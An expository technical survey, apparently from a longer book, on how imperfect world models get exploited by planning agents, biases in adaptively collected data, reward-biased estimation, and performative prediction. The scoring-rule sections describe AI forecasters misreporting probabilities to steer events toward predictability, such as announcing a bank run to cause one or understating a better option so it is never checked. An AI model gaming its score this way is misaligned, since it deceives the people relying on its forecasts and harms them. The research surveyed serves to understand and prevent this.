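The optimizer's curse is about forecasts that are too high, whether or not the agent chooses badly as a result. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is about the choice itself. In the earlier notation, where J(p*, π) is a policy's true return and J(p, π) its predicted return, a model is exploitable if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, for which

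J(p*, π) > J(p*, π′) and J(p, π′) > J(p, π)

The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable when the set of policies is large. The earlier example shows why once it includes a third, middling plan that always returns 2.2. A nearly correct model that puts the chance of the large payoff at 0.11 instead of 0.10 values the risky plan at 1.99 instead of 1.9, and it still ranks the three plans correctly.

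But an agent can also choose at random between plans. If it flips a coin between the safe plan and the risky one, it will earn 2.45 on average, but the model predicts 2.495. If it takes the safe plan a third of the time and the middling plan otherwise, it will earn 2.47 on average, which the model predicts correctly. The model therefore ranks the coin flip above the other mixture, even though the coin flip earns less. Any error in the probability, however small, would cause the model to rank some pair of mixtures in the wrong order.

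The general proof represents a policy by its probabilities of taking each action in each state. For any policy, one direction of change in these probabilities raises the real return fastest, and one raises the predicted return fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change form an exploitable pair. Avoiding such pairs therefore requires the directions to match everywhere in the set of policies. But return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and for functions of this kind, a match in one small region implies that the predicted and real returns give the same ranking of all policies.

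The theorem therefore implies that a model is exploitable on any set of policies that includes some policy and all small variations on it, unless the model ranks every policy in the set correctly or predicts the same return for all of them. The theorem doesn't cover environments where all policies are equally good. Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't prevent exploitability, because the result also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within a given distance of the best. It also holds for the set of policies that nearly always take the same action whenever they are in a given state.

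A developer might instead give the agent a short list of policies to choose from. This can work, as it does for the three unmixed plans when the model's estimate is 0.11, but it isn't guaranteed to work in general. In this respect the theory differs from an earlier theory of reward hacking by Joar Skalse and colleagues. They define reward hacking as the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions instead of two models of the world. They showed that for almost any finite list of policies and any reward function, there is another reward function that ranks the list somewhat differently without reversing any pair. For example, it might treat two policies as equally good when the original prefers one.

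*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee fails for world models. Its counterexample is an environment with two states and a reward for taking the right action in each. One policy is right in both states, one in only one state, and one in neither. Every possible model ranks these three policies in the same order, so there is no alternative ranking, and no model can mislead the agent about them. The paper leaves open what conditions would restore the guarantee. Until they are known, a developer with a short list of policies has to check that particular list.

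Whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would also reverse it in the real environment. That function rewards the agent for being in situations the worse policy visits more often and penalises it for being in those the better policy visits more often. However, a wrong reward function can cause reversals that a wrong model cannot. For example, if reward depends only on which button the agent presses, a wrong reward function can favour the wrong button, but no error about the consequences of pressing it can affect the return.

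### How far ahead it is safe to plan

In the example with mixtures, the agent loses only 0.02 by trusting the model, so the paper also defines a weaker property. A model is ε-exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order and the real and predicted gaps between them are both larger than ε.

Whether this can happen depends on how wrong the model is and how far ahead the agent plans. Let δ be the largest error the model makes about the probability of any event at the next step, in any state and after any action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. No pair of policies is ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is at most

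H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

If the developer tolerates reversals of up to 1 and the model is never off by more than one percentage point, then H is 11 steps. Reducing the maximum error a hundredfold, to 0.01 of a percentage point, extends H to only 101 steps. A rougher rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which gives 10 and 100 steps in these two cases.

The paper proves with a simple worst case that the formula can't be improved without further assumptions. A machine earns 1 at every step until it breaks for good. One button is harmless, and the other breaks the machine with probability δ at each press. The model swaps the two buttons, so an agent that relies on it presses the harmful one. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the harmless button returns 100 and the other about 50. The agent therefore loses about half its return, even though the model's probabilities are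 never off by more than one percentage point.

Most errors do less damage than the formula allows. The paper gives two examples of exploitable models found by computer search, with γ at 0.9 and a maximum return of 10. In one, δ is 0.81 and the largest reversal is 0.66, while in the other, δ is only 0.64 but the largest reversal is 4.35. The formula allows reversals of more than 8 in both cases. So δ is a poor guide to how badly a particular model will mislead an agent.

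The error δ is also hard to measure, because it is the worst error anywhere, including in situations the recorded data doesn't contain, whereas training makes a model accurate on average over that data. The formula shows how steeply the required accuracy rises with the horizon, but a developer usually can't use it to certify a model.

A ranking doesn't show how much the agent could lose. Even the version of the definition with ε depends only on the smaller of the predicted and real gaps between two policies. Suppose the model ranks one policy above another by 0.01, but the first policy's real return is lower by 20. An agent that follows the model loses 20, yet the definition counts this as a reversal of only 0.01. The condition on the horizon is stronger because it keeps every predicted return within ε of the real one, so the policy the model ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best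 one available. Beyond that horizon, the loss has to be measured in experiments with particular agents.

A ranking of plans also doesn't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. If every forecast were too high by the same amount, the ranking would still be correct. When an agent picks the wrong plan, the model may have overrated that plan or underrated a better one. Which of these errors lasts depends on the data the agent collects.

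### Which errors survive

As with the restaurants in the earlier example, an agent discovers that it has overestimated a plan by trying it, but an underestimate can last because the agent avoids the plan. Correcting an overestimate this way requires training on real results, which Dreamer 4 could not do while it was practising in imagination.

Suppose an agent knows that plan A returns 2. Plan B returns 2.5, but the agent's first reading of it is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. All later readings are exact. The agent estimates B's return by averaging its readings. After the first reading, it always picks whichever plan looks better.

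If the first reading is 3.5, the agent keeps choosing B, and after 100 readings its estimate is 2.51. If the first reading is 1.5, the agent chooses A from then on, and its estimate of B stays at 1.5. The first reading was right on average, but the final estimate is 0.495 too low on average. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains the general pattern in the same way. Estimates that start too high drift back to the true value, while estimates that start too low stay too low.

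Shin and colleagues give an exact formula for this bias. If N is the number of times the agent tries an option, the average error in its estimate is

−Cov(estimate, N) / E[N]

The covariance is positive whenever the agent tries an option more often because it looks good, so the bias is negative. In the example, B's estimate is high when N is 100 and low when N is 1, and the formula gives a bias of −0.495.

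An overestimate can also go uncorrected if it is too small to make the agent switch plans. If B really returned 1.5 and the model put it at 1.8, the agent would stay with A and never discover the error. But the agent would switch to any untried plan with a higher forecast than its current one, so no such plan can remain untried. If the current plan's forecast is accurate, any untried plan that is actually better must therefore have a forecast that is too low. This assumes the agent tries whatever looks best. People who avoid checking for bad news, for instance, can leave their optimistic errors uncorrected instead.

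Shin and colleagues also warn that estimates from such data are not always too low. Reporting an option because its results look good pushes the reported figure up, as in the optimizer's curse, and so does stopping a test when the results look good. Suppose a developer tests the risky plan only until it first yields 10. The average estimate of its success rate will be 0.256, although the true rate is 0.1. The agent switches to the risky plan at 0.22, so the average estimate is high enough to produce the wrong choice.

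The downward bias is much smaller if the agent explores. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated its size for methods that add a bonus to each option's average, with a larger bonus for options the agent has tried less. For two equally good options under UCB1, a standard example, their formula gives a bias of about 0.13 standard errors after a thousand trials and 0.10 after a million, if the standard deviation of rewards is 1. If one option is better than all the others, the bias in its estimate is far smaller. Larger bonuses reduce the bias further, but the agent then chooses inferior options more often, and halving the bias roughly quadruples the reward lost.

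### Right about what it does

The same thing happens with full world models, where researchers call it closed-loop identification. The agent fits the model to its record by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the record most probable. It then follows the best policy according to that model and repeats both steps, much as a Dreamer-style agent does.

*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) traces the theory back to a 1974 result by Mandl. He showed that the loop finds the true model if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state, because whatever the agent does then provides evidence against all the wrong models. This condition rarely holds. Two models can make the same predictions about plan A but different ones about plan B, and an agent that only carries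 out A can't tell which model is right.

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, dropped Mandl's condition and considered a finite set of candidate models that includes the true one. The estimates settle on a model p̂ that correctly predicts the results of π̂, the policy that is optimal under p̂, but may be wrong about other policies.

Its errors do have a direction, however. Write J_max(p) for the highest return that any policy can achieve if the world behaves as p predicts. Then

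J_max(p̂) = J(p̂, π̂) = J(p*, π̂) ≤ J_max(p*)

The first equality holds because π̂ is the best policy under p̂, and the second because p̂ correctly predicts the outcomes of π̂. The inequality holds because π̂ can't do better in the real world than the best policy. So the model's estimate of the best achievable return is either correct or too low. In the example, an agent stuck on A has a model in which the best possible return is 2, when it is really 2.5.

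*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) studies agents that repeatedly choose among a set of options without deliberately exploring, and gives a condition for when they avoid this trap. Such an agent avoids it from any starting data only if the average reward of each inferior option is enough to reveal that the option is inferior. For example, an agent that knows one of its plans returns 2.5 will try other plans if its current one returns only 2. If the condition fails, there is a decoy, a possible world where some inferior option has the same average reward as in the real world but is the best option available. An agent may be unlikely to mistake a decoy for the real world, but if it does, its own data will never correct the error.

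### A bonus that fades

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, found a way out. Since the fitted model can only be too pessimistic about the best achievable return, they added a bias in the other direction. In the notation that Mete and colleagues use in *Optimistic World Models*, the agent picks the model p that maximises

α(t) · J_max(p) + (1/t) · Σ log p(s′|s,a)

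The first term favours models in which high returns are possible, and α(t) is its weight. The second term is the average log-probability of the t recorded steps, so it measures accuracy. In Kumar and Becker's method, reward-biased maximum likelihood, α(t) must shrink to zero as the record grows, but more slowly than 1/t, so that t · α(t) grows without limit.

Multiplying the whole objective by t shows why, because the second term becomes the total log-probability of the record. If a model is wrong about what the agent is currently doing, its deficit on this total grows in proportion to t, and a fading bonus can't make up for it. If a model is wrong only about abandoned plans, new data don't change its deficit or lead. A bonus of t · α(t) will eventually outweigh any fixed lead, and the agent will then try something that the pessimistic model had ruled out.

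Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*, show that for simple choices with normally distributed rewards, the method reduces to giving each option a score of

average reward so far + t · α(t) / (2N)

where N is the number of times the agent has tried it. The agent then picks the option with the highest score.

In the earlier example, the agent tried B once, got an unlucky 1.5, and moved to A, which returns 2. If α(t) is 1/t, the bonus t · α(t) is always 1. B scores 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and A always scores slightly more than 2, so the agent never goes back to B. If α(t) is log(t)/t, the bonus grows slowly. After four tries of A and one of B, B scores 2.30 and A scores 2.20. The agent tries B again, gets 2.5, and soon settles on B, returning to A only occasionally. If α(t) stays at 1, the agent also discovers that B is better, but the bonus continues to influence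 its choices, and it goes on choosing A 38% of the time.

Like the earlier example of training for accuracy and reward together, this method trains the model directly on reward. The weight on reward was fixed in that example, so more data would not have removed the distortion. Here the weight fades, so more data does remove it, as long as the agent keeps trying the plan.

In the long run, Kumar and Becker's agent earns as much on average as if it had known the true dynamics from the start. The earlier chain showed that J_max(p̂) is at most J_max(p*). The bonus stops the final model from being too pessimistic, so J_max(p̂) is also at least J_max(p*). The two are therefore equal, and π̂ is optimal under the true dynamics. Liu and colleagues and Mete, Singh and colleagues later showed that the total reward lost to exploration can be kept to the order of log t, the best possible rate for simple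 choices among options.

These guarantees assume that the true model is among the candidates, which is unlikely for a neural network modelling a complicated environment. To reach the log t rate, the bonus also has to be large enough relative to the gap between the best option and the next best, and the agent has to estimate that gap as it goes. *Optimistic World Models* applies the same objective to Dreamer-style agents, without these assumptions or the guarantees that depend on them.

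The forecasts also remain too high for plans the agent has rarely tried while the bonus is active. In the two-plan example, with normally distributed rewards of standard deviation 1, the biased model rates a plan above its average so far by t · α(t)/N. After five total trials, this excess is 1.6 for a plan the agent has tried once. The excess helps the agent decide what to try next, but someone who wants to know what the plan will return should consult a second copy of the model, fitted to the same record without the bonus.

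## Forecasts that change what they predict: the theory of scoring rules

The biases in the last section came from noise and gaps in what a model had learned. But a forecaster who knows the exact odds and is scored only on accuracy can still have a reason to misreport them. This happens when people act on the forecast, as in the earlier bank run example, because the forecast then helps cause the event it is scored on.

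### Can a published forecast be correct?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. In their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the first formal replies to 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. They asked whether a forecast could still come true after everyone had heard it.

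Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters like to help an underdog, so the candidate loses half a point for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 60% then produces a result of 55%. A forecast of 56.7% is a fixed point, meaning that it produces the result it predicts.

A fixed point always exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows a forecast of p, with both between 0 and 1. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so the graph of R starts on or above the diagonal, where R(p) = p, and ends on or below it. Because the graph is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point.

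The argument fails if people act on a threshold. For example, a school might tutor any student whose forecast chance of graduating is below 50%. If a student has an 80% chance with tutoring and a 40% chance without it, any forecast below 50% leads to a true chance of 80%, and any other forecast leads to 40%, so no forecast is correct. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that public schools often do assign help by such a cutoff.

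Economists continued to disagree about how often a correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases where public forecasts are self-defeating. Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may have no reason to publish it.

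### What an accuracy score rewards

A proper scoring rule is a way to score probability forecasts under which honest reporting gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Squared error is a common example. If the forecaster reports p, the loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. When the true chance is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

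The term (p − q)² measures how inaccurate the report is, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. The second term is 0.25 for a fair coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance. If the forecaster can't affect q, the best report is p = q.

Now suppose that reporting p makes the true chance 0.1 + 0.8p. The expected loss becomes 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

| Report | True chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Expected loss |
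|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The only honest report is 0.5, and it has the highest expected loss. A report of 1 is ten percentage points too high, but it makes the event so much more predictable that the forecaster's expected loss is still lower.

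This differs from the flattering predictions of earlier sections, because the score doesn't depend on whether the event is good or bad. If the event is a bank failure, a forecaster scores as well by announcing that it is certain as by announcing that it is impossible. Hudson warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that forecasters could therefore push inflation, crime or health toward whatever is easiest to predict. In the most extreme version of this worry, a forecaster could push a person toward death because a dead person is easier to predict than a living one.

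### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, gave machine learning a general framework for forecasts that affect their own data. Let θ be the parameters of a model, D(θ) the distribution of data that results when people use it, and ℓ(z; θ) its loss on an example z. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that it brings about:

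PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the model itself brought about. In the example, the optimal reports are 0 and 1. The stable report is 0.5, because the event then happens half the time and no other report would fit those outcomes better.

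Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any change in performative risk into learning, which is the change in loss on the existing data, and steering, which is the change that comes from altering the data. Suppose a forecaster moves from 0.5 to 1. On the old outcomes, the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5, but the new report changes the outcomes and brings the loss down to 0.1. The forecaster has learned nothing about the event, and the whole improvement comes from steering.

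Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They fit a new model to the data that the last one produced, deploy it, and repeat. In the example, each round replaces p with 0.1 + 0.8p, so a forecaster that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70, and gradually approaches 0.5.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the largest distance the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model. The number γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss in the parameters, and β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.8, so the distance shrinks by a fifth each round.

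Outside this range, retraining can cycle without settling. If a forecast of 80% for a traffic jam leads drivers to stay away and cuts the chance to 20%, and a forecast of 20% brings it back to 80%, retraining will alternate between the two forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still gives the same condition. Neural networks rarely meet it, because their loss doesn't curve upward everywhere as the parameters change. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) requires the loss to curve upward only as the predictions change, but it sets a stricter limit on how the data can respond.

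Convergence doesn't guarantee a good score. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how much the loss can vary with the data. In the example this bound is 0.8, which rules out no reports, because they all lie within 0.5 of the stable one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin.

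A more recent result also separates honesty from performance. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, such as 70% of the time when it gives them a 70% chance. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a developer can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however the outcomes respond, by choosing at random among the forecasters from earlier rounds of training. But such forecasts can also have the worst possible performative risk and explain none of the variation in outcomes, as a constant report of 0.5 does in the example.

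Someone who hears a forecast of 0.5 learns the true chance of the event, so 0.5 is not a bad forecast. Someone who hears 1 is misinformed about that chance, and the low loss at 1 is useful to them only if they want the event to happen or value certainty for its own sake.

### How far the best report is from the truth

The influence in the example is strong, but weaker influence has the same effect on a smaller scale. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. If a report of p makes the chance 0.6 + 0.2p, the honest report is 0.75, but the report with the lowest expected squared error is 0.83, which makes the true chance 0.77.

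A forecaster can gain from a small misreport if the forecast influences the outcome and the true chance is not exactly one half. If the forecaster moves a distance d away from an honest report, the loss from inaccuracy grows in proportion to d², while the gain from a more predictable outcome grows in proportion to d. For small enough d the gain is larger. At a true chance of one half there is no such gain, because a small change in the chance makes the event neither more nor less predictable.

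Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. For every strictly proper rule, there is a case where the only fixed point scores worse than some other report. They also show that if the outcome's probability responds to the forecast through a randomly drawn smooth function, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and best.

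They then limit the size of the error. Let L be the largest change in the true chance per unit of change in the report. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true chance is q and the forecast has no influence. If G has a slope of at most S and a curvature of at least c, then the best report is wrong by at most

L · S / c

For squared error, this means that the best report p is wrong by at most L · |p − ½|. If L is below 1, p is at most L/(1 − L) · |p − ½| from the fixed point. Both limits are exact for the coin, where they are 0.07 and 0.08. Whatever the value of p, it is never wrong by more than L/2. For the logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability given to what happened, that limit is about 0.22L.

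When L is above one half, the largest errors get smaller again, because almost any forecast comes close to fulfilling itself. In the example with L at 0.8, the limit is 0.4 but the best reports are wrong by only 0.1. So a small error does not show that the forecaster had little influence on events. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated about 950 random cases with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases.

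The incentive to misreport is weak when the forecast has little influence. By misreporting, the coin's forecaster lowers the expected loss by only 0.004, from 0.1875 to 0.1833. If the influence were a tenth as large and the honest report were still 0.75, the gain would be about 0.00003, which could easily disappear in the noise of training.

With strong influence there may be several honest reports, and the score can favour a bad one. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The chance of a run after a forecast of p is

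p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct. Under squared error, the honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 score equally well. But the best report of all is 1, with an expected loss of 0.054. It announces a certain run and causes one 94.6% of the time.

For events with only two outcomes, an unusual scoring rule can force the best report close to a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, which can be written so that the expected score is

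e^(Kp) · (1/K + q − p)

The best report is then wrong by at most L/K. In the example where the chance is 0.1 + 0.8p, setting K to 80 makes the best report 0.55 and the true chance 0.54. But the same small misreport lowers the expected score about 600,000 times as much when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one half. Training with this score would put almost no pressure on a model to be accurate near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a tight guarantee has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response with a given L.

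Self-defeating forecasts bias the report in the opposite direction. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Suppose the favourite would have an 80% chance of winning if the forecast had no effect. The honest forecast is then about 73%, but the best report under squared error is about 68%. Understating the favourite's chance keeps turnout up, which raises the true chance to 76% and makes the result easier to predict.

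Chan also considers audits that penalise misreports. For the coin, an expected penalty of five times the squared misreport would reduce the overstatement from 0.083 to 0.009, but no finite penalty would remove it. A flat fee with an audit penalty would remove it, because the forecaster then gains nothing from a predictable outcome. But the auditor has to know what an honest report would have been, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

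### When a forecast guides a choice

One way to remove the influence is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. The forecasts then can't change the outcome of a given action, but they can change which action people take.

Suppose option A has a 0.6 chance of success and option B has a 0.2 chance. A manager asks an expert for a forecast of each, picks the option with the better forecast, and scores the expert by the squared error of that forecast. If the expert is honest, the manager picks A, and the expert's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the expert instead gives A a 0.1 chance and is honest about B, the manager picks B. The expert's expected loss falls to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

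The expert faces no penalty for the false forecast about A because nobody tries A. Exaggerating B would also get B chosen, but the manager would then test the exaggeration. Understating A, the better option, therefore carries a smaller penalty, and every forecast that anyone checks will be accurate.

Under squared error, the expert favours the option whose chance of success is further from one half. This does no harm if A's chance is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, because A is both better and more predictable. Hudson describes a similar example by Othman and Sandholm, who introduced the problem in 2010. They proved that if the manager always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee the best choice.

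Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that the manager can restore the expert's incentive to be honest by sometimes choosing at random. The manager gives every option some chance of being picked, then divides the expert's loss on the chosen option by its chance. If the manager picks the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, a loss on the other option is multiplied by 20. The division cancels the chance of being picked, so the expected total is the loss on A plus the loss on B, or 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 for an honest expert. Lowering the forecast for A to 0.1 raises the total to 0.65.

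Because the manager chooses B 5% of the time, the overall chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.58. That loss is small here, but it wouldn't be if B were a dangerous medical treatment. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Making the bad action very rare doesn't solve the problem for a machine-learning system, because training then needs an enormous amount of data to include any trials of that action.

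Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the expert should choose the action and receive a reward proportional to how well it turns out. If the reward for success is 1, the expert expects 0.6 from A and 0.2 from B, so it picks A. This aligns the expert's interests with the manager's, but the manager must be able to put a value on every outcome. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the manager values or whether the manager can report it honestly. The manager also doesn't get a forecast for each option, though those forecasts may be useful in themselves.

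Paying an expert for good outcomes would be a poor way to get an honest published forecast. In the example where a report of p makes the event's chance 0.1 + 0.8p, an expert who is paid 1 if the event happens will report 1. The event then has a 90% chance, but the expert would also have reported 1 if the report had much less influence on the event.

### Setting two experts against each other

Hudson proposes asking at least two experts and scoring each relative to the others. With two experts, each expert's score is the other's loss minus their own. An easily predictable outcome lowers both losses equally, so neither expert gains by bringing it about. The manager takes the most favourable forecast for each option and picks the option that looks best on those forecasts.

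Suppose both experts are honest about A and B. The manager picks A, and both experts have an expected score of 0. If one expert instead says that A has a chance of 0.1, the manager still picks A because the other expert says 0.6. The dishonest expert's expected loss is then 0.49 and the honest expert's is 0.24, so the dishonest expert's expected score is −0.25. If the dishonest expert exaggerated B's chance to 0.9, the manager would pick B, but that expert's expected score would be −0.49.

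If both experts make A look worse than it is, the manager picks B and both score 0. Either expert can gain 0.25 by telling the truth about A, so this is not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the manager picks the best option and every expert is honest about it. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all experts alike, all actions alike and all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

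The proof assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities. The guarantee holds even if the experts aren't completely honest about options the manager rejects. If the manager averages the forecasts instead of taking the most favourable one, the simple result holds only for two experts. With more than two, one expert alone may be unable to correct the others' lies, so the result holds only if the experts can act together or the manager chooses partly at random.

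The list of options also has to be detailed. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecast for a restaurant can still influence which dish they order. Hudson shows that the manager can search a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so a thousand options would need about ten comparisons.

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, deliberately letting the gradient pass through the effect of a forecast on the choice of action. Without zero-sum scoring, the model became very accurate about the actions it steered the simulated decision-maker toward, but less accurate across all actions. The decision-maker's results also levelled off earlier and lower. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving.

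A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Scoring a model against an identical copy of itself worked about as well as blocking the gradient through the choice, because the two methods produce nearly the same updates. Scoring two slightly different predictions from the same model against each other worked faster and better. Hudson suggests that this led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions. If so, some of the benefit came from better data. The simulation is also too simple to show how well the method would work with experts who have different information.

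### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a way to stop a forecast from influencing the outcome used to score it. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. After the paper's "counterfactual oracle" produces an answer, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone. The oracle receives a score only in those cases, once the outcome is known. Readers' reactions therefore cannot affect the score, so the best answer is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it.

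Suppose a town has a 90% chance of flooding if nobody issues a warning, and a 10% chance if a warning leads it to build a barrier. The oracle reports 90%, and the town builds the barrier. The forecast was useful even though the chance of flooding is now 10%. It would be less useful to someone who wanted to know whether the barrier would be enough, because the oracle is not rewarded for forecasting what happens after people read its answer.

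Training is also slow, since a device that hides 1% of answers needs about 10,000 questions to give the developer 100 scores. When people are choosing between options, the developer can score a hidden forecast only for the option they would have picked without seeing it. People could pick at random whenever the forecast is hidden, but then, as in the method of Chen and colleagues, they would sometimes take a bad option.

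### Training that ignores the forecast's own effect

The remaining remedy changes how the score trains the forecaster. In ordinary supervised learning, the training code treats each recorded outcome as a fixed number and adjusts the forecast to fit it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this amounts to putting a stop-gradient on the outcome, so the gradient leaves out any effect the forecast had on it.

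In the example where a report of p makes the chance 0.1 + 0.8p, suppose the current report is 0.6. The true chance is then 0.58, so ordinary training lowers the report slightly, toward the fixed point at 0.5. A method that also accounts for how the report changes the chance would raise it, because the expected loss falls as the report moves from 0.6 toward 1. Reinforcement learning can do this, since it tries different reports and reinforces those that score well. Two developers could therefore use the same squared-error score on the same events and train their forecasters in opposite directions.

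Oesterheld and colleagues argue that forecasters trained to ignore their influence would be safer, since they are honest and have no incentive to prefer one fixed point to another. But then nothing in the training favours a good fixed point either. In the bank example, retraining settles at a 10% chance of a run if the starting forecast is below 0.6, and at 90% if it is above. The starting forecast therefore determines whether the bank is likely to survive, even though the final forecast is honest in both cases.

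Ignoring the influence also does not correct a mistakenly low forecast for option A. As with the abandoned plans in the last section, someone has to try A to expose the error.

When no single correct forecast exists, a random mixture of forecasts can be used instead. Farina and Perdomo study no-regret methods, whose average loss comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight, judged on the same outcomes. They prove that choosing at random among the models such a method has produced is approximately stable, however people respond to the forecasts. But finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when forecasts strongly influence outcomes, even if such a model exists.

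In the tutoring example, a forecaster that retrains only on the latest outcomes alternates between 0.8 and 0.4. Retraining on the whole record is a no-regret method for squared error, and its forecasts settle close to 0.5, with about a quarter just below the cutoff and the rest just above it. Half of the students then graduate, so the forecasts are right on average. But they are poor estimates for individual students, because a student with a forecast of 0.49 gets tutoring and has an 80% chance of graduating, while one with a forecast of 0.51 gets no tutoring and has a 40% chance.

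The incentive to influence events can also return from outside the training code. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a developer who tries many versions of a learning algorithm and keeps the one with the best total score. If the forecasts affect the outcomes during those trials, a version that reports 1 in the running example has a loss of 0.1 and beats an honest version with a loss of 0.25. Hudson adds that a model trained only on historical data might still learn to search for whichever report will score best, and could then start to exploit its influence once people begin to act on its forecasts.

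## Experiments with robots and game players trained inside learned simulators

In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber measured model exploitation in a game where the player dodges fireballs. They fitted a world model to recordings of random play and trained a policy entirely inside it. The policy found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, no better than moving at random. When they made the model's predictions more random, the policy could no longer rely on this trick, and the resulting policy survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. In 2019, Janner and co-authors limited the effect of model errors in another way. Their agent started from states it had really visited and predicted only a short stretch from each, so errors had little time to build up. *World Models for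 Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues, still lists short predictions among the practical requirements for robots.

### False successes before any policy training

Many recent experiments use robot arms. The policy is usually a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The world model is a video generator. Given recent camera frames and a planned series of movements, it generates the frames that should follow. A classifier then labels the generated video a success or a failure, and the policy receives a reward for each success.

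These video models often predict success for movements that fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of a robot completing its task and altered the movements partway through, for example by opening the gripper too early. They ran the altered movements in LIBERO, a set of robot tasks in a conventional physics simulator, to find out which ones failed. The world model they tested also outputs a value for how well the task will go. This value was above one half for 79% of 484 verified failures, and its average was only 0.002 higher for successes than for failures.

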